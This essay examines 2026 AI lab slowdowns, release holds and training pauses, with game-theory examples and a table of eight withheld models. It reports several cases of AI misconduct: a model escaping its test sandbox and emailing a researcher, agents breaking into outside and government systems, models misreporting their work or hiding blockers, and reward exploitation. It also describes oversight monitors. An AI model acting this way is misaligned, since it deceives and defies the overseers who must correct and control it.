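### Two laboratories and the price of continuing

A simpler example allows for such rewards and penalties. Two laboratories must each decide whether to continue at full speed or slow down, and each gets a number, with a higher number meaning a better result. If both continue, each gets 2. If both slow down, each gets 3, because they have time to make their models safe and neither falls behind. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4.

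In a simple model, two laboratories each choose whether to slow down or continue. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if the other continues. Both therefore continue and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get from both slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used that name for the laboratories' position in July 2026.

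Now any laboratory that continues loses 1.5 from its payoff. This loss could represent the expected damage from an accident, customers who lose trust, or staff who resign.

| What the laboratories do | Result at first | Result when continuing costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both continue | 2 each | 0.5 each |
| One slows alone | 0 for it, 4 for its rival | 0 for it, 2.5 for its rival |

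If its rival slows down, a laboratory now does best by slowing down too, since 3 is more than 2.5. If its rival continues, it still does best by continuing, since 0.5 is more than 0. It is therefore stable for both to slow down or for both to continue, and each laboratory's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a laboratory should slow down if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

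The more a laboratory fears the consequences of continuing, the less certain it needs to be that its rival will slow down before doing so itself. If the harm it feared were 1.8, it should slow down if the chance that its rival would do the same exceeded 20%. If the harm were 1.2, the chance would have to exceed 80%. Whatever its rival did, the laboratory would continue if the harm were below 1 and slow down if it were above 2. Risk aversion can therefore grow for years without visible effect and then suddenly lead a laboratory to slow down.

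Verification can replace trust when the cost lies between those limits. This does not conflict with what Armstrong and his colleagues found about information. Knowing a rival's strength lets a team work out how much care to sacrifice to win. Verification lets it confirm that the rival has really slowed down, so it can slow down too without falling behind.

### The case that people can choose to slow down

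Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, questioned the payoffs in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it too quickly, often because they assumed an arms race. If a powerful AI would probably kill its makers along with everyone else, winning the race is worth very little. In the example, that would make the cost of continuing greater than 2, and a laboratory that believed this would slow down even if its rivals did not.

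Grace also listed valuable technologies that societies have held back. Researchers agreed to a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, and almost no country pursues the genetic modification of humans, even though no international treaty explains this. These cases show that restraint is possible without a world government. They are weaker precedents for AI, because no company had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake in human gene editing, and the DNA moratorium lasted only until scientists agreed on safety rules.

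By 2026 many employees of the leading laboratories wanted at least the option of slowing down. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July and is reproduced in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on his blog, thezvi. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would make pacing possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to use if slowing ever became necessary.

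In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day and found 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A few days later the software developer Simon Willison gave the number as 1,324. Amodei and Kaplan signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. He noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

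Kaplan's signature is consistent with his reason for dropping the promise to pause. He had said that it made no sense for one company to bind itself alone, and the signatories likewise wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Unlike people who think competition always defeats restraint, the signatories believe governments could change the situation.

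The statement attracted so many people partly because its wording was mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, wanted it to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but thought that many people would not have signed it because of the word "stop". Readers who judge willingness to slow down by the number of signatories will therefore probably overestimate it.

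OpenAI's leaders had taken a similar position a month earlier, in June. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when needed.

### What Amodei proposed

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei went further and argued that companies must start slowing the growth of capabilities now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

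He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three parts: evaluators embedded in each company, limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

In the two-laboratory example, evaluators could provide verification by giving each company some assurance about what the other was doing. Altman's reply also met one of the example's conditions. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he said, according to The Indian Express. He added that OpenAI had been discussing little else of such importance in recent weeks. But agreeing in principle is still some way from setting a joint limit. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were legally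 difficult and would need government support. An OpenAI employee who signed the July statement mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

In November Amodei argued that competition can reward caution as well as punish it, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he says, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's influence, and a practice that appeals to recruits may not slow a laboratory down.

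Amodei also proposed five elements for a law on frontier developers, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, sets out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
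- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A model much more capable than its predecessors could not help to develop later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he gave no figures for the thresholds.

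He thinks such rules must be compulsory, since a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. So the most prominent advocate of pacing doesn't claim that voluntary restraint is enough, and he still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet Anthropic had by then postponed its next pretraining run, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had declined in February to promise that it would act alone, but it did so in November, describing its steps as experiments that it might not continue.

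Critics objected to the proposals for opposite reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules written around companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that slowing down was not enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

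### The White House accord and the problem of China

The White House accord of 29 September came between Amodei's two essays. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

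None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models. An outside auditor could reassure one developer that another's safeguards work, but not that the other has slowed down. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it can't be enforced in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He also gave the companies a reason to hurry. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing, with China in mind.

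In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's proposals but finds them too small. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI and wants it to go much more slowly. The group's main objection concerns China. It estimates that if every improved model from January 2027 had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping with AI research, that research would be fully automated about two months later than otherwise. AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. These are middle values from wide ranges, and they come from a simulation of events that have not happened. They still give some reason to doubt that a 90-day rule would slow research by 90 days for every model.

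The disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference. Lifland's group thinks many years are needed, far more than America's lead over China, so a deal with China is probably unavoidable. It recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China refused, American developers would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing.

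Slowing first is a bad choice in the two-laboratory example if the other side continues. But both sides in the example choose at the same time, and a pause that China could verify might change China's expectations and therefore its actions. Nobody has tried this between governments.

### Five points of fact

Some people think alarm drives money and talent away from AI, while others think it attracts them. Some think competition defeats caution, while others think developers can slow down. They disagree about five things that evidence can at least partly settle.

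1. Releases. If competition defeats caution, a developer should give up a release hold soon after a rival offers something comparable. If restraint is a real choice, some holds should last longer than that. If alarm works as advertising, a withheld model should make customers keener.
2. Training. Believers in restraint expect a training pause to make the next model later. Those who trust in competition expect a short pause, with the lost time soon made up. Fear could also change the pace with no pause at all, by leaving laboratories short of money and staff or by giving worried people a reason to found new ones.
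3. Money. Huang and Atkinson expect frightened investors to hold back, and their opponents expect warnings of great power to bring more in. A developer that slows down might also lose investors to one that doesn't, which would make its restraint hard to sustain.
4. People. Alarm may keep graduates and researchers out of the field, or draw in those who want to make AI safe. Amodei's argument needs something more specific, that researchers prefer careful employers in large enough numbers for rivals to notice.
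5. Replacement by rivals. When one developer waits, others may do the same work at about the same time, in which case the frontier hardly slows. They may instead wait too, or turn out to be further behind than they seemed.

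## Models held back from release, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept models from general release in at least eight cases, citing caution. The best-known case is Google's chatbot, but OpenAI had withheld a text generator before it. Anthropic announced a hold in late 2026 that was still in force that December.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, but published only a much smaller version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, to produce convincing fake news. It began a "staged release" of successively larger versions in May and published the full model in November, nine months after the demonstration.

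The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 never appeared, probably in part because similar models were already available. Two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August 2019. The engineer Chip Huyen, then at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because the work was "very easily replicable", though she said it might set a useful precedent. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls OpenAI's worry reasonable at the time because the company did not know what it had made.

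Some AI researchers dismissed OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model as a publicity stunt. The decision did make OpenAI much better known, but that doesn't show the company wanted publicity more than safety. OpenAI wasn't selling language models at the time, so holding GPT-2 back cost it no sales and is weak evidence of how much a developer will give up to avoid harm.

Research continued throughout. GPT-2's results won over many people at OpenAI who had doubted language models, and Dario Amodei, then at the company, came to think that making them larger might be the fastest route to AGI. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

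### Google's chatbots and the fear of embarrassment

Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 but said it was not offering a public demonstration because safety and bias were difficult to deal with. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and let small groups of people try it in a few narrow settings from August 2022. The general public had no Google chatbot until Bard opened in March 2023, more than three years after Google described Meena.

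In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, then withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. In November 2022 Meta published Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, and withdrew the public demonstration after about three days because it produced authoritative-sounding nonsense. Google's hold began before Galactica's release, so of the two only Tay can have influenced its early caution. But Galactica was a recent example when Google's employees asked their managers about ChatGPT a few weeks later.

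At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that a chatbot would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Google was already using LaMDA's technology in its search engine, for instance to recognise when someone might need personal help. Dean said the company wanted to bring such models out from "under the covers", but that it was "super important we get this right".

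Google's size helps to explain why it held back its chatbot while OpenAI released a similar one. ChatGPT also gave confident wrong answers, as The Independent noted, and its popularity grew anyway. But people weren't used to trusting OpenAI for facts, as they trusted Google every day. Google's fear of errors had some basis. In February 2023, its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day after reporters found a factual error in an advertisement for Bard.

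A commercial explanation fits the same facts. Search and related advertising brought Google about $162 billion in 2022, more than half of Alphabet's revenue. Search engines earn money when people click on sponsored links, and a chatbot that answers the question directly gives them less reason to click. On this view, Google held back its chatbot to avoid losing advertising revenue, not because it feared an accident or a scandal. That would be an ordinary calculation about profit rather than risk aversion.

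Pichai gave another account in April 2026, on a podcast with John Collison. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he said the internal chatbot could still give dangerous or inconsistent answers because it had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. He added that Google had high standards for search products. If he is right, Google was withholding an unfinished product, but he was speaking more than three years later and had an obvious interest in portraying a late start as a choice.

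It is hard to tell from Google's actions whether it held LaMDA back to protect its reputation, its advertising, or both. Using LaMDA behind the scenes in search avoided both embarrassing answers and lost clicks. Google's haste after ChatGPT also fits either motive, because a popular rival gives a company more to lose by waiting, whether it fears for its reputation or its advertising. But Pichai's and Dean's remarks in December 2022 are fairly good evidence that reputation was part of the reason, since the two men were explaining an unpopular decision to their own staff.

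Whatever Google's motive for keeping LaMDA internal, its researchers continued their work. In April 2022, while LaMDA was still unreleased, they described PaLM, a language model with about four times as many weights as LaMDA. Some researchers, however, left because Google would not release what they had built.

### The first Claude, and GPT-4

Anthropic had a version of Claude, its first product, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but delayed releasing it for roughly six months. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic did this because it was unsure how safe such a new technology was and unsure that it wanted to start a race. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences", because Anthropic might otherwise have had the success that ChatGPT had.

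This account comes from Amodei himself, who told it to illustrate Anthropic's culture. Anthropic was a young company with no experience of serving customers, so it might have needed some of those months anyway. The delay also doesn't seem to have postponed the race by much. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Anthropic was still holding Claude back, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023.

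OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later, although Microsoft had put an early version into Bing the month before. OpenAI wrote in the system card, a document on the model's risks published at launch, that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements.

The GPT-4 system card describes what OpenAI called "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would make rivals race, lower their safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason it spent six months on safety work before launching the model. It also asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch might affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce the acceleration, but OpenAI did not wait the extra six months.

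GPT-4 is therefore a mixed case. OpenAI acknowledged the risk of a race and accepted some of it. It spent part of the seven months on ordinary product work that any company would have done, since making a model follow instructions reliably improves both its safety and its sales. The forecasters' reasoning implies that a release can speed up research at other companies, so holding a model back might slow the frontier by denying rivals a demonstration of what is possible, even if the developer's own researchers lose no time.

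### Claude Mythos Preview

After GPT-2, developers mostly released models with added safeguards instead of withholding them. In April 2026, however, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports Anthropic's announcement that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. When researchers asked an early version to try to break out of an isolated test environment, it gained access to the internet and emailed the researcher Sam Bowman. It also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

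Anthropic shared the model with about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, so that they could repair flaws before criminals had a comparable tool. It offered $100 million in credits for the work. thezvi reports in *AI #172* that Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June with strong safeguards.

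In October, Amodei listed this hold among nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He said Anthropic had had Mythos-class models since February and had waited for stronger cybersecurity safeguards before general release (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He was replying to a critic at an advocacy group, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

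Caution delayed the release by at most four months, from February to June. Anthropic would have needed some weeks to test the model and prepare a launch even without safety concerns. If that work took six weeks, caution accounts for about two and a half months of the delay. Amodei gave no figure for the lead or for how much of it he thought Anthropic had lost, so his estimate can't be checked against this one.

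Anthropic may have gained publicity by waiting, as OpenAI had in 2019. Limited computing capacity may also have been a motive, since serving 50 organisations takes far fewer chips than serving the general public. But the evidence of danger was much stronger than it had been for GPT-2. thezvi accepted Anthropic's account because the company had demonstrated many of the flaws and persuaded the largest technology and security companies to cooperate, which would have backfired quickly if the danger were invented. Bau (2026), who wondered in 2019 whether withholding GPT-2 meant much, admits he has always found Amodei's case for building the most powerful AI first a little convenient.

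There is no public evidence that the hold slowed Anthropic's research. By the start of September the company was selling a successor, Fable 5.1. A developer can also learn from a restricted release some of what it would learn from customers, and the users in this case were among the people best able to judge the model's skill at finding flaws.

### Astra in August

OpenAI's Astra is the case that most closely connects a release hold with a delay to research. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cybersecurity ability. It had seen the results only over the previous few days. It increased its testing of the safeguards against misuse and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

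Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, 27 days later. By then OpenAI had confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. In one test it built a complete attack on a well-protected web browser, so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer.

OpenAI also described its work on safeguards during the delay. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test set very hard hacking tasks and left chances to cheat by attacking nearby security systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI took these results as evidence that the safeguards were good enough for release. The results suggest that caution changed the model as well as its release date, although OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and some of the improvement came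 from work that began before August.

It is uncertain how long OpenAI held Astra back, because the company had never announced a release date. It wrote only that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. The government does not seem to have ordered the delay, since an official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the White House of its plan.

OpenAI held Astra back despite competition from Anthropic, which had been selling Fable 5 since June. OpenAI believed Astra was better than Anthropic's best models, so each week of waiting was a lost chance to overtake a rival. But OpenAI did not want a long hold. Sam Altman wrote at the time that keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was not a good strategy, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.

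OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to a small group only briefly. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model to businesses first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's plan to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. The public version also interrupted users more, with monitors that could halt a task that looked unauthorised and that OpenAI warned would sometimes stop legitimate work.

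Research also slowed, but mainly because of decisions other than the release hold. OpenAI had paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that did not involve Astra. The stricter security rules then stopped some internal work on Astra itself. The release hold caused neither delay. The same fears led OpenAI to restrict research and sales at about the same time, so the length of the hold is a poor measure of how much research OpenAI lost.

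### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled in September

OpenAI cancelled an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, a few weeks before its planned October launch. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

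Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting back honestly. By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up a working product with an improvement customers would notice, just before the developer conference where it usually presents new products.

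OpenAI had reason to cancel the release to protect itself as well as the public. In the preceding week it had told the *New York Times* that its agents had targeted two US government websites, at the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The attorney general of Florida had asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Another scandal would have been unusually damaging that week, and a model that misreports its own actions is likely to cause one.

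OpenAI permanently withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from customers but kept its base model. Engadget reports that the company planned to use that base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the bad behaviour, and correct it with reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports that refinement of the model would continue. OpenAI did not tell ITPro whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Webtekno's Turkish article *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at the developer conference.

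Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By the company's figures, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had planned to release a new Astra in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on the intended date. The model they received may well have been better than the one planned for October.

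GPT-6.2 Astra had related faults. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests were more likely to leave out that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI considered this serious enough to give it its own heading, "Blocker Deception", in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The company may have released the models because it had fixed the worst of what stopped GPT-6.1, or because it judged the remaining dishonesty tolerable. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because OpenAI has not published the level of dishonesty at which it would refuse to release a model.

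In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's cancellation of the rollout but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought companies should slow deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-6.1 Astra, apart from a separate pause in training the week before.

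### Anthropic's hold of November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, the company did so because its safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. The pause had no published end date.

The pause may cost Anthropic little in its first weeks. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the company had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, so it already had recent products to sell. But Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks and investors were watching its growth, so it had less incentive to invent a reason for delay.

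This hold affected the company's internal work more than the Mythos hold seems to have done. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", which Scripps News attributes to setbacks in launching models internally as well as commercially. Internal delays can slow research directly. Anthropic also separately postponed pretraining, which would have delayed research even without the hold.

### Delays that governments imposed

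Some models became unavailable in 2026 for reasons unrelated to their developers' caution. In June, soon after Anthropic ended its own hold on Mythos-class models, US export controls restricted two of the company's models until late that month. Measuring Anthropic's hold by when customers could reliably buy a Mythos-class model would include the weeks of government restrictions and overstate the company's caution.

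The Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on the day OpenAI launched Astra. The ban stopped one customer from using the model but did not stop Anthropic from releasing it. The Florida attorney general's petition could have delayed OpenAI's training if a court had granted it. Neither action counts as a voluntary hold, although a developer may hold back a model partly to avoid such an order.

### What the holds delayed

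| Models | Length of hold | Stated reason | Other plausible reasons | Frontier research meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | 9 months for the full model | Fake news and other misuse | Publicity | Continued; GPT-3 followed in 2020 |
| Meena and LaMDA (Google, 2020 to 2023) | About 3 years | Safety, wrong answers, reputation | Search advertising; an unfinished product | Continued; the larger PaLM followed in 2022 |
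| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022 to 2023) | About 6 months | Uncertain safety; reluctance to start a race | A young company's need to prepare | No sign of delay |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2022 to 2023) | About 7 months after training | Safety work; fear of hastening a race | Ordinary product work | No sign of delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | About 4 months | Skill at cyberattacks | Publicity; limited computing capacity | No sign of delay; Fable 5.1 on sale by September |
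| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | 27 days from announcement to launch; planned date unknown | Possible Critical cybersecurity ability | Damage from the Hugging Face incident | Delayed, mainly by separate limits on training and internal work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Cancelled; successor 2.5 to 7 weeks after the planned date | Deception; exceeding users' authorisation | Bad publicity; legal pressure | Continued on the same base model; separate training pause the week before |
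| New advanced models (Anthropic, from 30 November 2026) | No end date | Weak safeguards against misuse | Recent updates already on sale, so a low cost at first | Delayed by later internal launches and a separate postponement of pretraining |

In six of the eight cases, there is no public evidence that the hold itself delayed research. In the other two, Astra and Anthropic's November hold, research slowed, mostly because the company also restricted training or internal use. Outsiders can see launches much more easily than experiments, so the count could miss some delays, such as time engineers spent on safeguards. It also leaves out any model that a company withheld without telling anyone.

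The holds also offer evidence on whether competition overrides caution. The earlier ones ended after a rival had succeeded. A copy of GPT-2 was public before OpenAI released the original, Google opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, and Claude became available a week before Bard. In 2026, however, OpenAI delayed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while Anthropic was selling strong competitors, and Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models within two weeks of the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. A close rival therefore doesn't always prevent a hold. Competition may still have kept the 2026 holds short, since OpenAI had a new Astra on sale within weeks both times, whereas Google had waited for years when it had no close rival.

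### What lost revenue and feedback could cost later research

Holding back a model could slow later research by reducing the money available for it, even if the hold doesn't restrict work inside the laboratory. Nobody has published an estimate of this effect for any of the eight cases. In an invented example, a company holds a model for four months and loses $500 million of sales a month, or $2 billion in all. If it would have spent a quarter of that on research, it loses $500 million of research funding. With a research budget of $20 billion a year, that is 2.5% of the total, or about nine days of spending.

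The financial loss might be smaller because customers may buy later and the chips that would have served them can run experiments in the meantime. It might be larger if customers sign long contracts with a competitor, or if investors see the delay as a sign of weakness and demand higher returns. The loss from a hold of a few weeks, such as Astra's, would hardly affect research, but a hold of several years might if a competitor used the time to build a business that funded its own research.

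Feedback from users is harder to value. Users show a developer which tasks matter to them and where the model fails, often in ways that testers had not thought of. Their conversations and ratings can also help train the next version, though a company can pay people to rate answers instead. If Pichai is right that LaMDA needed more training on human feedback, holding it back may have prolonged the fault that justified the decision, since Google had few outside users to learn from.

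By 2026 a developer could learn much of that without a general release. Its staff used a new model for most of the day, and a restricted release added outside experts, as it did when Mythos was held back. OpenAI found the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests, before any customer had the model. Still, some faults appear only when many people use a model. OpenAI expected to keep adjusting Astra's safety checks after the launch, because it could not know in advance how often they would interrupt people doing harmless work.

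## The training pauses of 2026 and the measured pace of research

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training as well as holding back finished models. Most of the stoppages came in the months after both companies disclosed in July that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Stopping training affects research more directly than holding back a release, because researchers have to wait for something they would have used, such as a better model or the result of an experiment.

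### OpenAI's two pauses

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped all runs on its research computers in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked the other jobs one by one. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs about how its models behaved. Many jobs involving Astra were also waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did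 not quantify either.

The company openly admitted this even though it had good reason to tell customers that its next model was on time. It also had a reason to look careful after a scandal, but its safety framework had left it little choice but to pause once Astra seemed to have reached the Critical level. The company had never before paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In this case, a published commitment seems to have had some effect on the company's decision.

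In a newsletter the same week, OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". It also did not announce any halt to pretraining.

The monitoring that OpenAI added in August may slow its research more than the pause did. Automated detectors now follow all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI reviewers. OpenAI estimated that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, with wide variation. Work that needed 100 chips now needs about 120, so with a fixed supply of chips the company gets through about a sixth less of it. Over a year, that is equivalent to stopping the work for more than eight weeks, four times as long as the August pause. However, OpenAI can buy more chips, and it did not list pretraining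 among the work that the detectors cover.

OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, five days after an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access. It permanently abandoned that run. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it then suspended all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences again. The August safeguards had not stopped the run automatically as planned, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

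The suspension was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not say how long the pause would last or which other models it covered. It quotes Sydney von Arx, founder of the safety organisation Nightingale, who wondered whether OpenAI would patch the problem and resume as fast as possible or find its root cause.

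Whatever its length, the pause left no obvious gap in OpenAI's output. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks later. Five days after that release, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published training data that included an unreleased model from November, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Nobody outside the company can tell whether the pause delayed either model.

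### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had interrupted its training before the July disclosures. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, after the model had begun to exploit its scoring system and write notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Each environment consists of a task for the model to practise, the tools for it and a scoring rule. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. It did not describe the freeze as a halt to training. A company unconcerned about AI risk might have made the same repairs,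 since a model that learns to cheat is also a worse product.

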